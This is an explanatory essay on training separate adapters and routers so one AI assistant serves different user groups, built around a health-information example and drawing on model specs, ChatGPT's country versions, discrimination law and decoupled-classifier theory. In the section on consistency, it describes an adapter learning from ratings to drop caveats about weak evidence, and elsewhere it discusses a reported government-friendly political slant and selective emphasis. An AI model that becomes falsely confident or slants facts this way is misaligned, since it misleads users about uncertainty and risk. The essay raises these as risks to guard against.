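# Tuning an AI model separately for different user groups, and keeping its values consistent

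## How one model can behave differently for different groups

A company that runs an AI assistant usually gives everyone the same model, but it can also train small variants for different groups and send each request to the matching one. A group here means any set of users or requests that share an attribute, such as age band, country, language or profession, so one person can belong to several. OpenAI already varies ChatGPT for teenagers and for some countries. Separate tuning appeals to developers because people want different things from an assistant, and a single set of behaviors suits some of them poorly. The risk is that the variants may end up with different values.

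### The base model and the reward model

A large language model starts out as a base model, a network with billions of adjustable numbers, called weights, that a developer has trained to predict the next piece of text in a vast collection of documents. It can continue almost any text, but nothing so far has taught it to prefer a helpful answer to a merely plausible continuation. A second and much cheaper stage of training does that. (In work on adapters, "base model" means whatever fixed model lies underneath, which has often been through this second stage too.)

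*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI trained InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. People first wrote examples of good answers, and the model learned to imitate them. Then people ranked several answers to the same prompt, and a separate network, the reward model, learned to predict those rankings by scoring each answer. Finally, the language model wrote new answers, the reward model scored them, and training made the language model more likely to produce answers that scored higher.

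The scores have a definite meaning. If answer A scores r_A and answer B scores r_B, the usual formula for the probability that a person prefers A is

1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

Equal scores mean an even chance, and a lead of about 2.2 points means 90%.

What the reward model learns depends on whose rankings it is trained on. Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 contractors, mostly English speakers living in the United States or Southeast Asia, who agreed with one another about 73% of the time. For most comparisons, only one contractor gave a judgment, so the reward model learned a blend of their preferences with little record of where they differed. As an alternative, Ouyang and colleagues suggested training models that "can be conditioned on the preferences of certain groups", though they added that someone would still have to make hard decisions about which groups to choose.

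### A health assistant with four groups of users

Suppose a company runs a health-information assistant and has collected 100,000 ratings, each recording which of two answers a user preferred. In many of the pairs, one answer gives doses by body weight, the daily maximum and the adjustments for kidney disease, while the other gives only the essentials.

| Group | Rated answers | How often they prefer full dosage detail |
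|---|---|---|
| Lay English speakers | 70,000 | 30% |
| Lay speakers of other languages | 20,000 | 30% |
| English-speaking clinicians | 7,000 | 90% |
| Other clinicians | 3,000 | 90% |

If pairs of this kind occur equally often in every group, full detail wins 36% of the pooled comparisons (0.9 × 30% plus 0.1 × 90%). A reward model that cannot distinguish the groups would score the full answer about 0.6 points below the short one, while a reward model trained only on clinicians' ratings would score it 2.2 points above. A language model trained heavily on the pooled scores learns to give everyone the short answer, which clinicians reject nine times in ten. The damage would probably be smaller in practice, because the reward model's input includes the question, and some clinicians can be identified by their clinical phrasing.

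The table also shows a problem with splitting the model by profession. Lay users account for 27 of the 36 percentage points of demand for full detail, and clinicians for only 9. A "lay" version that gives the short answer would therefore fail to meet most of that demand.

### Adapters

Retraining every weight for each of the four groups would leave the company with four full-sized models to store and run. An adapter is a small set of extra weights that changes a model's behavior while the model's own weights stay fixed. The most important kind here is the low-rank adapter, or LoRA, which Hu, Shen and colleagues introduced in *LoRA* (2021).

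Much of the computation in a language model consists of multiplying a list of numbers, x, by a matrix of weights, W. A low-rank adapter adds the product of two smaller matrices, B and A, to W, so that Wx becomes Wx + BAx. Training adjusts B and A and leaves W unchanged. B starts as all zeros, so the adapted model is identical to the base model when training begins, and any later difference between them comes from the training data.

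*Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models* (2023) gives 4,096 as an example of a matrix's width. A 4,096 by 4,096 matrix holds 16,777,216 weights. In a rank-16 adapter for that matrix, A has 16 rows and 4,096 columns, and B has 4,096 rows and 16 columns. Each holds 65,536 weights, so the adapter has 131,072 in total, or 1/128 as many as the original matrix. A reduces the 4,096 incoming numbers to 16, which is the rank, and B expands those 16 back to 4,096. Four such adapters, one per group, would add about 3% to the matrix's weight count.

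The savings are larger still at full scale. Hu and colleagues worked with GPT-3, which takes up 350 gigabytes, and adapted only some of its matrices, at rank 4. Each adapter took up 35 megabytes, so the model with 100 adapters needs about 354 gigabytes, while 100 separate copies would need 35 terabytes. A server can switch groups by subtracting one BA and adding another. It can also keep the adapters separate from W and pick one for each request, which is slightly slower but lets it answer a clinician and a lay user in the same batch.

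An adapter can still have a large effect. In the same experiments, rank one or two was enough to adapt GPT-3 to some new tasks. The rank limits the number of directions in which an adapter can change the model, but not the size of the change.

Adapters can also be added together. In *Persona Learning from Feedback for Personalized AI Assistants*, Shen, Xia and colleagues (2026) trained separate adapters for warm, impersonal, concise and thorough manners. For a user who wants warmth and brevity, they combine the changes learned by those two adapters in fixed proportions, sometimes subtracting part of the changes learned for the opposite manner to strengthen the effect. The health company could try something similar for its smallest group. A clinician who writes in Portuguese might get a mix of the clinicians' adapter and one for other languages, instead of an adapter trained on only 3,000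 ratings. The company would have to check whether the mix behaves like the adapter it replaces.

### Routers

The router selects the adapter, or mix of adapters, for each request. It can be a one-line rule ("if the account belongs to a verified clinician, use the clinicians' adapter") or a small network trained on examples.

Some routers choose an adapter based on the user, so two people who make the same request can get different adapters. *RAIE* (2026) describes a recommendation system whose router turns a user's history into a list of numbers, finds the closest of several regions of preference, and attaches that region's adapter to a fixed model.

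Other systems choose an adapter based on the request, so the same words lead to the same adapter whoever typed them. Most of this research aims at competence and has little to do with values. *Effective LoRA Adapter Routing using Task Representations* (Dhasade, Kermarrec and colleagues, 2026) reports that more than 2,300 public adapters exist for a single Llama 2 model. Its router compares a request with stored examples of known tasks, such as translation, and blends the adapters that do best on the nearest ones. *Adaptive Minds* (Shekar and Krishnan, 2026) has no separate router, and the base model instead picks an adapter from a list of descriptions. With 30 adapters, it chose acceptably on 98.3% of 60 test queries, against 31.7% for keyword matching. The test set was small, and where adapters overlapped, any of several choices counted as correct. The task was also easier than the health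 company's, because the wording of a question gives clear clues to its subject, such as mathematics or medicine, but often none to the asker's profession.

A pediatric nurse at work and a parent at home might both ask for the maximum dose of ibuprofen for a child who weighs 20 kilograms. A router that uses only the text of the question must treat them alike. A router that uses account information can separate them, but it will also send the nurse to the clinicians' version when she asks as a parent, and it will miss clinicians who never stated their profession. Both designs misroute some requests, meaning they send them to an adapter meant for someone else, but the errors affect different people.

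A router can use both the user's profile and the text. *CuMA* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) turns a profile into a sentence, such as "A 55-year-old Buddhist resident of Thailand", converts the sentence into numbers, and feeds these to the router together with the model's internal representation of the text. The router then activates two of eight adapters. On a test built from the World Values Survey, an international poll about beliefs, this system predicted people's answers correctly 50.5% of the time, compared with 45.3% for a single model with all its weights retrained on everyone's data. It also beat systems whose routers had no separate profile input. But the task was to predict how a person with a given profile would answer, which almost by design favors a router that uses profiles. The result is weaker evidence about health questions, where many answers should not depend on the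 profile at all.

Shen and colleagues use a router that doesn't rely on a user profile. It chooses an adapter based on signs in the request or conversation of the help the person wants now. If there is no clear sign, the base model answers without an adapter. This would suit the lay users who want full dosage detail, provided they say so. However, in the single-turn experiments the researchers had rewritten each request to express a preference, and real users often don't express one.

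### Prompts and settings

A developer can get different behavior from one model without training anything. A system prompt is text that the developer places before the conversation, and according to Lawfare, it generally spells out the model's tone and intended uses. The health company could write one prompt for clinicians and another for everyone else in an afternoon. User settings let people choose for themselves. ChatGPT, for instance, has custom instructions and a memory of earlier conversations. A switch labeled "show full dosing information" would serve the lay users who want it, without the company having to guess who they are.

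Training can still achieve more than a prompt. In 2022 experiments by Ouyang and colleagues, people preferred the largest InstructGPT model to plain GPT-3 85% of the time, and to GPT-3 with a few worked examples in its prompt 71% of the time, so the prompt closed part of the gap. But GPT-3 had not been trained to follow instructions, and current models respond to prompts far better. More recently, Shen and colleagues found that their adapters fitted users' preferences better than prompts describing the same way of responding. Their models were small, with 4 and 8 billion weights, and another AI model judged the fit. A good prompt might well give a frontier model most of the benefit of training.

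Anyone at the company can also read a system prompt and change it the same day. Nobody can work out what an adapter does by reading its 131,072 numbers per matrix, so the company can learn this only by testing. Using four adapters means testing what are in effect four models, rather than one set of weights with several prompts.

### Three meanings of "consistent values"

People use "consistent values" in at least three ways, and whether four adapters leave the assistant with consistent values depends on which one is meant.

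In the strictest sense, consistency means giving everyone the same answer. If a user asks whether antibiotics cure a cold, all four groups should hear that they do not, because viruses cause colds and antibiotics do not act on viruses. Sun and colleagues call tasks like this, where the best response does not vary with the user's attributes, consensus tasks. They include mathematics and safety, and a single model is enough for them. Applied to every question, though, this rule would prevent the company from giving clinicians more dosage detail than it gives patients.

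In a looser sense, consistency means applying the same principles to different circumstances. One principle might be to give people what they need to act safely. For a pharmacist that could be the full dosing table, and for a patient the standard dose, the daily maximum and advice on when to call a pharmacist. Anthropic describes a similar approach in the constitution it publishes for its Claude models, "good judgment and sound values that can be applied contextually", but concedes that clear rules make violations easier to identify. This matters for separate tuning because when two answers differ, someone has to judge whether both follow from the same principle or the principle is vague enough to excuse any difference.

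In the third meaning, all versions share the same outer limits but can vary freely within them. No version of the health assistant helps a user poison a relative, but one may be brisk and technical and another slow and warm. OpenAI's Model Spec, its public description of how its models should behave, has this structure. According to OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), hard rules apply to everyone, but developers and users can change defaults such as tone, depth and format. Users under 18 get additional safeguards, so the limits are not quite the same for everyone. OpenAI rewrote the document around five values in October 2026, but the writer Zvi Mowshowitz compared the two versions and found that the red lines were unchanged and the hierarchy of instructions was fundamentally the same (*OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, 2026). Anthropic also keeps a few "hard constraints"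 alongside its broader principles.

An assistant can pass the third test and fail the second. Suppose the clinicians' adapter says when the evidence for a treatment is weak, but the lay adapter makes the same claim without that caveat because it learned from people who rate a confident tone highly. Neither adapter has crossed an outer limit, but the company is now honest about uncertainty with only one group. OpenAI lists truthfulness among the defaults that only an explicit instruction may change, and writes that these should not "quietly drift". An adapter that learns false confidence from ratings has drifted in this way, since no user asked for it, and a lay user who never sees the clinicians' answer is unlikely to notice.

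## Deciding which behaviors may differ between groups

In the health company's ratings, 90% of clinicians prefer full dosage detail. If 90% of another group preferred answers that leave out the side effects of vaccines, an adapter trained on the ratings would learn that preference equally well. The company therefore has to decide before training which preferences the adapter should satisfy, based on what the assistant owes the people who use it.

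### How much should preferences decide?

In *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences*, Gârbacea (2026) argues that a great deal of a model's behavior should vary, because training one reward model on everybody's rankings serves an average user who may not exist. Someone in the minority on formality, length and style gets a model that is wrong for them in all three ways.

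Gârbacea also appeals to Arrow's impossibility theorem. Arrow showed in 1950 that no method of combining individual rankings into a collective one can meet all of a short list of reasonable conditions. Gârbacea concedes that the theorem does not strictly apply to reward models, which use numerical scores, and takes from it only the idea that every way of combining preferences favors some values over others.

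That is fair, but it also counts against tuning by group. An adapter trained on all clinicians' ratings averages over them, although one in ten wanted the short answer. Gârbacea's argument leads to a model for each person, so a model for each group needs a further defense, such as the shortage of data about any one user. *Personalisation within Bounds* (Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues, 2023), which weighs the benefits and risks of personal models, lists essentialism among the risks, meaning that the system treats people as examples of a category they may not have chosen and may not resemble.

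Gârbacea would let style, format, length and technical level follow the user freely, because they mainly affect that user. Value-laden topics and vulnerable people call for safeguards in this view, including telling users what the system has inferred about them and letting them change it. Gârbacea would keep accuracy, safety-critical information and the handling of anything that harms third parties the same for everyone, whatever users say they prefer.

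The distinction between effects on oneself and effects on others explains most of which behaviors may differ between groups, but not all. A wrong dose mainly harms the person who takes it, yet Gârbacea rightly lists accuracy among the behaviors that should be the same for everyone. A better reason for keeping accuracy the same is that ratings record how people reacted to an answer, and those people usually didn't know whether it was true.

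A finer sorting for the health assistant might look like this:

| Behavior | Example | May it differ between groups? |
|---|---|---|
| Language and tone | Portuguese or English, brisk or warm | Yes |
| Level of detail | Full dosing table or the essentials | Yes, if every version keeps what its readers need to act safely |
| Default caution | How readily it tells people to see a doctor | Yes, where the groups' circumstances really differ |
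| Contested moral and political questions | Whether assisted dying is wrong | Only when the user asks for a viewpoint |
| Facts | Whether antibiotics cure a cold | No, though their relevance can |
| Hard limits | Helping someone poison a relative | No |

Kirk and colleagues instead ask who should set each bound. In their scheme, the law sets restrictions that nobody can waive, the company adds its own restrictions and requirements, and users adjust whatever is left.

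OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) has a similar nested structure, with five levels of authority. Root rules apply everywhere. Only OpenAI can vary system-level rules, for instance by a user's age. Developer instructions rank next, followed by user instructions and then "guidelines". Some of the Spec's own defaults have user-level authority, and only an explicit instruction can change them. Implicit cues, such as the context or a user's history, can override a guideline.

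If most people in a group like blunt answers, a user's membership in that group suggests that the user may like them too, so an adapter could reasonably shift a guideline for the whole group. But membership is not an instruction from the user, so the adapter should leave the user-level defaults alone, however popular a change would be.

### Tone, detail and caution

Almost nobody objects to varying tone. *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that OpenAI's October 2026 revision of its Model Spec dropped most of the detailed style rules so that style could follow users' preferences. Gârbacea cites gains of 15 to 30% for personalized models on LaMP, a benchmark with tasks such as writing a headline or an email subject line the way a particular person would. These gains support adapting style but have little bearing on whether to adapt values.

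Deciding what counts as style is the hard part. The passages OpenAI retired include two that told the model to love humanity and to be curious, and Mowshowitz objects that neither is just a stylistic preference. The health company could make the same mistake. Dropping the reassuring phrases from the clinicians' adapter changes only its tone. But if the adapter also no longer recognizes when a nurse begins to describe her own symptoms, it has lost a concern for the user that every version should have.

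Varying the level of detail is nearly as easy to defend, since clinicians and patients need different amounts. But a shorter answer leaves out facts, so the company needs a way to tell which omissions are harmful. One test is whether a lay user would act differently after seeing the clinicians' answer. For example, most people don't need a table of dose adjustments for kidney disease, but someone with kidney disease might take too much of the drug without it. The lay version can leave out the table, but it has to tell people with kidney disease to check with a pharmacist before taking the drug.

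Default caution means how readily the assistant warns, asks a question first or declines. A physician treating an overdose needs to know at what dose a drug becomes toxic, and advice to consult a physician wastes her time. The same question from an anonymous account at night could come from someone in danger. So there is a good case for more caution with the anonymous user, and OpenAI already adds protections for teenagers. But anyone can claim to be a physician. An over-cautious answer annoys a real one, who probably has a reference book, while an incautious answer could help someone die.

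How cautious a model is with each group should also depend on the group's circumstances rather than its ratings. If Portuguese speakers rate warnings lower than English speakers do, that is a reason to write better warnings in Portuguese, not fewer, because Portuguese speakers face the same risks.

### Contested moral and political questions

Some countries permit assisted dying and others punish it, and people within each country disagree about whether it is right. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore et al., 2024) distinguishes three ways for a model to reflect such disagreement.

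- An Overton-pluralistic model sets out the range of reasonable answers in a single reply. The name comes from the Overton window, the range of views that a society treats as acceptable.
- A steerably pluralistic model answers from a particular viewpoint when someone specifies it, so a user can ask what follows from Catholic teaching.
- A distributionally pluralistic model gives each answer about as often as a given population does. If 65% of a country approves of assisted dying, about 65% of the model's replies approve too.

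The distributional form suits researchers who want to simulate a survey. Sun and colleagues measured something related when they predicted people's answers to the World Values Survey. But the distributional form is poorly suited to giving advice, because two neighbors could ask the same question and get opposite answers by chance.

An Overton-pluralistic reply needs no separate tuning, since the same text can serve everyone. But somebody must decide which answers are reasonable, and that range differs between countries. For steerability, a company could train an adapter for each religious or political tradition. This does little harm if users pick the viewpoint themselves, but it is much harder to defend if the router picks it from a profile. Many Brazilians are not Catholic, and a Catholic with a dying parent may want to hear the best case against her church's position.

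OpenAI's 2025 Spec combines the first two forms. By default, the assistant responds to moral questions by presenting the relevant laws, norms and cultural perspectives without taking a side, although it should say plainly that slavery and genocide are wrong. On request, it argues for almost any position, including, in one of the Spec's examples, that Stalin was a good leader. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* gives a reason for this restraint. If the company trained models to choose which instructions to obey based on its own view of what is good for society, it would be "in the position of adjudicating morality at a very broad level".

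Anthropic more directly defends a single character for all users. In its constitution, it compares Claude to an actor who changes voice and manner but keeps the same values. It also asks Claude to be even-handed on divisive political questions, so that people on every side can trust it. Mowshowitz describes OpenAI's document as rules of action and Anthropic's as an account of character and virtue, and thinks the October revision widened the contrast. A company with four adapters can check a rule such as "take no side by default" in each one. A consistent character is harder to check, but it covers situations for which nobody wrote a rule.

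Giving every user the same character has drawbacks. The people who write it usually work at American companies. Gârbacea cites research in which models' opinions were closer to those of liberal, educated Western people than to those of other groups, and notes that models asked what a wedding looks like tend to describe a Western one. Making the character neutral does not stop it from influencing people. Gârbacea cites an experiment in which prolonged use of language models led to nearly 70% more essays that stayed neutral on contested questions. OpenAI concedes that a neutral assistant may be controversial where people see a clear moral wrong.

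A model with personalized values, by contrast, can keep confirming what a user already believes, and may be able to predict which arguments would sway that user most. People also change their minds partly because they encounter disagreement, and an assistant that always agreed with them would remove some of it. Gârbacea acknowledges these risks and proposes that personalized systems still expose people to opposing views.

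Both sets of arguments allow users to choose a viewpoint, but neither supports assigning one based on a user's country or religion. Assigning a viewpoint by group has the faults of both approaches, because it confirms what members are expected to believe and ignores those who believe something else.

Local norms are a harder case than political opinions, because following them is often good manners. The October revision added a default on following relevant social norms, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). In some countries, doctors have traditionally told the family about a cancer diagnosis before or instead of telling the patient. If a patient there uploads a scan report that shows cancer, the assistant can respect the custom by asking how much she wants to know, but not by telling her the scan is clear.

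### Facts, emphasis and hard limits

The relevance of a medical claim may depend on who asks, even though its truth does not. Metamizole is a common painkiller that Brazilian pharmacies sell without a prescription. American regulators withdrew its approval in the 1970s because in rare cases it causes a dangerous loss of white blood cells. A Brazilian who asks about headaches should probably hear about the drug and its risk, while most Americans have no use for the information. Here the company would do better to group people by country than by language, since a Portuguese speaker in Boston cannot buy metamizole at a local pharmacy.

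The published positions conflict on emphasis. Gârbacea includes it, along with style and tone, among the things a system may adapt. OpenAI's 2025 Spec lists selective emphasis among the ways an assistant could improperly steer a user. Suppose one answer about a vaccine spends four sentences on rare side effects and one on the disease, and another does the reverse. Every sentence in both may be true, but readers will still come away with different ideas of the risk.

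OpenAI's position seems safer for health information. The company can also test whether people who read either version end up with about the same estimate of the risk, as they should. Tone and order can vary as long as those estimates stay close.

Hard limits are the easiest to classify, provided the company keeps the list short. Any rule the company would relax for a verified toxicologist belongs under default caution. The remaining hard limits cover behavior that no user's profession or nationality would justify.

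Gârbacea considers the objection that personalization would destroy shared standards because nobody could audit or regulate billions of differently behaving systems. Gârbacea replies that systems can adapt within bounds that hold for everyone, and that today's single models already treat users inconsistently. This answers the objection in principle, but the bounds protect people only if someone can confirm that every adapter stays within them, and fine-tuning can shift values that nobody meant to change.

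### The country versions of ChatGPT

OpenAI's most extensive public plans to adapt its AI for different groups are for countries. In May 2025, it offered governments a "customized ChatGPT" for their citizens, adapted to the local language and culture, through its OpenAI for Countries program (OpenAI, 2025). It presented the program as a way to spread "democratic AI", and its stated principles included preventing governments from using AI to amass control.

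The rules for these versions came on February 6, 2026, in OpenAI's *Making AI work for everyone, everywhere* (2026). Some limits apply to every deployment. No version may enable severe harms such as persecution or mass surveillance, and OpenAI will not allow anyone to use its models for manipulation or to erode participation in civic processes. Further commitments cover products that OpenAI itself offers directly to consumers, such as ChatGPT:

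- Localization may change language or tone, but "it cannot change the substance or balance of facts presented".
- If the law requires ChatGPT to leave something out, each affected reply must state what type of information is missing and why, without revealing the content.
- ChatGPT must also identify any information added for a country.
- People must have easy access to trustworthy safety-critical information.

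OpenAI's example was a pilot for students in Estonia that builds local curricula and teaching approaches into ChatGPT Edu, the company's product for educational institutions. Most of this fits the rules easily. A student who learns fractions by her teacher's method gets a different explanation of the same mathematics. History would be harder to fit within them, because writing a history curriculum also involves choosing which events matter.

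On the same day, Albergotti (2026) reported in *OpenAI in talks with Abu Dhabi’s G42 to create specialized ChatGPT version* that OpenAI was working with G42, an Abu Dhabi technology group, on a ChatGPT tuned for the United Arab Emirates. G42's chairman is the UAE president's brother and national security adviser. OpenAI officials told Albergotti that the version was for use by the country's government. It would be fluent in the local Arabic dialect and might come with content restrictions. One person who had worked on the project said the UAE hoped the chatbot would express a political line consistent with the monarchy's. To make such a version, OpenAI adds new layers through further training instead of retraining the full model, much as the health company would add an adapter.

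A political line would almost certainly change the balance of facts, which would break OpenAI's rule in the consumer version of ChatGPT. But the rule covers only consumer products. The 2025 Spec encourages businesses and other organizations to follow the same commitments but does not require it. The stated reason is that their users can always turn to the ordinary ChatGPT. Albergotti confirms that the global version will stay available in the UAE, with notices where Emirati law prohibits content. So the reported project might well comply with OpenAI's rules as written. The limits on every deployment would still apply, but OpenAI would have to judge whether its own customer's pro-government slant amounts to manipulation. The report of the slant also rests on a single unnamed source, who described what the UAE wanted, not what OpenAI had agreed to build.

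The consumer rules also have a gap. The Spec says that localization must not override anything above the level of a guideline, "except as it relates to legal compliance", so a government that wants the model to follow a political line can pass a law requiring it. The duty to disclose omissions offers some protection, since users would at least learn that something was missing. That works well for a deleted paragraph but badly for a slant that training has spread through word choice and emphasis, because no single reply has an identifiable piece missing.

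The Spec's promise of safety-critical information has no legal exception, so it can also conflict with the law. If a country banned all information about abortion, a woman bleeding heavily after taking abortion pills would still need to know when to go to a hospital. OpenAI's published principles would support both telling her and obeying the ban. Kirk and colleagues' scheme has a similar problem, because it puts law in the outermost tier.

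OpenAI has since extended its work in the UAE. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *OpenAI Abu Dhabi deals put AI to work on permits and investments* that the company signed four agreements in Abu Dhabi on November 2, 2026. In one project, models check applications for permits and certificates against the emirate's regulations, starting with food imports. Officials can trace each assessment to the rule behind it, and they make the final decisions. Under a separate five-year agreement, G42 subsidiary Inception42 will help bring OpenAI's models to government, businesses and schools.

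Checking food imports requires no political outlook, so the first project doesn't show what happened to the tuned chatbot. The agreement on schools is more relevant to the rules. Because a school is an organization, a version made for schools could fall outside the consumer commitments, even though its users would be children, who have less freedom than a civil servant to look for another source.

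### When the law decides

Legislators have already decided this question for some attributes and some decisions. US law is strictest where a system makes decisions about people. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act forbids employers to treat applicants differently because of race, color, religion, sex or national origin, with narrow exceptions for jobs that require, say, a particular sex. Since 1991 it has also forbidden them to adjust employment test scores or use different cutoffs based on any of those attributes. An employer that scored men's résumés with one model and women's with another would therefore run a serious legal risk, even if both models predicted job performance better than a shared one.

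The Equal Credit Opportunity Act places similar limits on lenders and adds marital status and age to the list. A lender may still use age in a statistically sound scoring system, as long as the system does not count being 62 or older against an applicant.

The EU's Racial Equality Directive, adopted in 2000, covers employment and publicly available goods and services. With few exceptions, it forbids treating anyone less favorably because of racial or ethnic origin. It also forbids rules that look neutral but put an ethnic group at a particular disadvantage, unless the rule serves a legitimate aim by appropriate and necessary means. A separate directive on employment covers religion, disability, age and sexual orientation, and allows more differences in treatment by age.

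These laws do not stop the health company from tuning by profession, which they do not protect, or from answering Turkish speakers in Turkish. But because language often goes with ethnic origin, an adapter that gave Turkish speakers in Germany less detailed or less accurate advice could count as indirect discrimination, even if no one intended it. A router that used ethnicity or religion directly would also have to comply with EU data protection law, which generally bars companies from processing such data without explicit consent or another specific exception.

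## Estimating what separate models would gain

The health company may give clinicians more dosage detail than lay users get, but it doesn't yet know how much a separate clinicians' model would help. Every extra model costs money to train and test, so the company needs an estimate before it commits. Most of the theory on this question concerns classifiers, models that choose between two labels. The theory fits reward models fairly well, because they do a similar job with pairs of answers, but it fits language models less well.

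### When one rule cannot serve two groups

*Decoupled classifiers for fair and efficient machine learning* (Dwork, Immorlica and colleagues, 2017) begins with two groups for whom the same clue predicts opposite outcomes. Suppose the health company's lay users like every answer that is less technical than average and dislike the rest, while clinicians do the reverse. A model has to use an answer's technicality to predict whether the user will like it. The simplest kind, a linear rule, multiplies each input by a fixed weight, adds up the results and predicts "yes" if the total is above zero. If lay users are the majority and the rule does not use the user's group as an input, the most accurate version is right about every lay user and wrong about every clinician.

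Adding the group as an input barely helps. The rule then has this form:

predict "yes" if w₁ × technicality + w₂ × group + b > 0

The weight w₁ is the same for everyone, so the group term can raise or lower the threshold for clinicians but cannot reverse the effect of technicality. A rule that is always right for lay users can be right at most half the time for clinicians, by making the same prediction for all of them. No linear rule does better than 50% on both groups at once. Two separate rules, which Dwork and colleagues call decoupled classifiers, make no mistakes because each has its own w₁.

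The cost of coupling measures the damage from making groups share a rule. For a given family of models, such as all linear rules, it compares the lowest loss that a single model can reach with the lowest loss when each group has its own model from the family. Loss here is the average penalty for errors. The cost of coupling is the largest difference between these two losses across all possible populations.

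Using one linear rule for every group instead of separate rules can raise the error rate by at least 25 percentage points, as an example with two yes-or-no inputs shows. Suppose clinicians want full detail about dosage and short answers about diet, lay users want the opposite, and the four combinations are equally common. If the combinations are drawn as the corners of a square, the two that call for full detail are diagonally opposite, so no straight line separates them from the other two. Any single linear rule therefore gets at least one case in four wrong, while separate rules get none wrong. A decision tree, which applies a series of yes-or-no tests, can handle this example by testing for the group first. But if a pattern depends on one more input than a size-limited tree has room for, using one tree for every group again raises the error rate by at least 25 percentage points.

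When the cost of coupling is positive, there is a population in which, whichever single model the company picks, another model in the same family would lower some group's loss by at least that cost. This is a worst case, and the company's own users may be nothing like that population. The cost also depends on the family of models. It is zero for decision trees of unlimited size, because such a tree can split by group first and then grow a complete tree for each.

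A single model can also serve a minority badly in ways that its accuracy doesn't show. Dwork and colleagues trained classifiers to recognize suits in photographs, using 462 pictures of men in suits and 44 of women in suits. A single classifier and a decoupled pair, with separate classifiers for men and women, were both 94.5% accurate. But the ten women whom the single classifier ranked as most likely to be wearing a suit included one in a tuxedo, who was not in the decoupled pair's top ten. Telling the single classifier each person's gender did not change its list. It may have been selecting women dressed like men in suits. The researchers present this as an anecdote and don't generalize from it.

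### Trading accuracy against parity

Even with separate models, the company may want some results to be equal across groups, such as how often the assistant misjudges whether someone needs urgent care. Dwork and colleagues ask the designer to express this goal as a joint loss, a formula that scores all the groups' models together. The formula combines errors with differences between groups, and a weight sets how many extra errors the designer will accept for a smaller difference. The method trains several candidate models for each group, some of which predict "yes" more often than others, and keeps the combination with the lowest joint loss.

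The designer has to choose the weight with care. For two groups with error rates e₁ and e₂ and a weight w on parity, one natural joint loss is

(1 − w)(e₁ + e₂) + w |e₁ − e₂|

Suppose the assistant misjudges urgency in 10% of cases for English speakers and 30% for everyone else, and the company cannot yet reduce the 30% error rate. The company could leave things as they are, or make the English version worse until its error rate is also 30%.

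| Weight on parity | Joint loss at 10% and 30% | Joint loss at 30% and 30% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.35 | 0.45 |
| 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.15 |

With a weight of 0.75, the company gets a better score for harming English speakers, although nobody else gains. Rewriting the formula shows why:

2w × (the larger error rate) + (1 − 2w) × (e₁ + e₂)

When w is above 1/2, the total number of errors has a negative weight, so more errors can lower the loss. At exactly 1/2, only the worse-served group's error rate counts.

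Dwork and colleagues compare this to a teacher whose curriculum must close the gap between two groups of students within a semester. If no curriculum can bring the weaker group up in that time, the teacher can best narrow the gap by misteaching the stronger one. They conclude that a gap between groups can be a good measure of unfairness and still be a bad thing to minimize. They allow for cases in which equality matters so much that a lottery would be better than any difference. Urgent medical advice is surely not one of them, so the health company should keep the weight at or below 1/2.

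### Results on 47 datasets

To see how often separate models help, Dwork and colleagues tried their method on 47 datasets from OpenML, an online collection. They had no sensitive attributes to work with, so they split each dataset into groups by the first yes-or-no feature with at least 100 examples for each answer. That feature was a wife's level of education in one dataset and the row of the white king in another, about chess. They chose problems with at most 20 inputs and kept at most 10,000 examples per group.

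They then fitted linear regressions in three ways: without group membership as an input, with it, and separately for each group. The separate models could also learn from the other group's examples at a reduced weight. The researchers chose that weight by testing on held-out data, which took 275 regressions per dataset.

Separate models reduced the loss on many datasets and increased it much less often. The results appear as scatter plots without a count of wins, so the experiment doesn't give a typical size for the gain. The clearest finding was that separate models worked much better when each could also learn from the other group's data. When they learned only from their own group, a single model that had the group as an input clearly beat them on a number of datasets.

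These tests favored splitting because a linear regression can do little to treat groups differently on its own. The arbitrary choice of groups probably made splitting look less useful, though, because a chess king's row is less likely than a person's profession to change the right answer.

### The benefit of splitting

The cost of coupling describes the worst possible population, and a company wants to know about the one it has. For that purpose Wang, Hsu and colleagues (2020), in *To Split or Not to Split*, define the benefit of splitting. It is how much the worst-served group's loss falls when each group gets its own best model instead of one model that ignores groups:

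benefit of splitting = min_h max_s L_s(h) − max_s min_h L_s(h)

L_s(h) is the loss of model h in group s. For the first term, the company chooses one generic model to minimize the worst-served group's loss. For the second, each group gets the model that suits it best, and the term is the highest loss among the groups. With unlimited data, the benefit cannot be negative, because every group could use the generic model.

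In the health company's ratings, 90% of clinicians and 30% of lay users prefer full dosage detail. Suppose the two groups send identical requests, and define the loss as the distance between the predicted and the true share. A generic model must predict one number, p, for everyone. Its loss is 0.9 − p for clinicians and p − 0.3 for lay users, so changing p lowers one group's loss and raises the other's by the same amount. The worst-group loss is lowest at p = 0.6, where both groups have a loss of 0.3. Separate models predict 0.9 and 0.3 and have no loss, so the benefit of splitting is 0.3.

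Now suppose the groups never ask the same things, perhaps because clinicians always use technical terms that lay users never do. A generic model can then predict 0.9 when a question contains those terms and 0.3 when it doesn't. Those predictions are right for both groups, so the benefit of separate models is 0.

So separate models help when the groups disagree about the right answer but send similar inputs. Wang and colleagues prove that, with this loss, the benefit is never more than half the groups' average disagreement, and is exactly half when their inputs are identical. Suppose a fifth of each group's dosage requests could have come from either group, and the rest reveal the user's profession. The generic model then makes errors only on the ambiguous fifth, so the benefit is 0.2 × 0.3, or 0.06.

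*Group Alignment-Induced Sycophancy* (2026) describes training models on the survey answers of 13 demographic groups, after dropping any question on which all the groups being compared had the same most common answer. This makes sense for learning how the groups differ, but the models aren't trained on the answers the groups share, which a developer who wants its models to have the same values would want to protect.

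### What the benefit leaves out

A loss of 0 does not mean that every user is happy. Even a perfect clinicians' model disappoints the one in ten who wanted the short answer. The company can count such users directly:

| What the company does | Disappointed lay users | Disappointed clinicians | All users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short answer for everyone | 30% | 90% | 36% |
| Full answer for everyone | 70% | 10% | 64% |
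| Short for lay users, full for clinicians | 30% | 10% | 28% |

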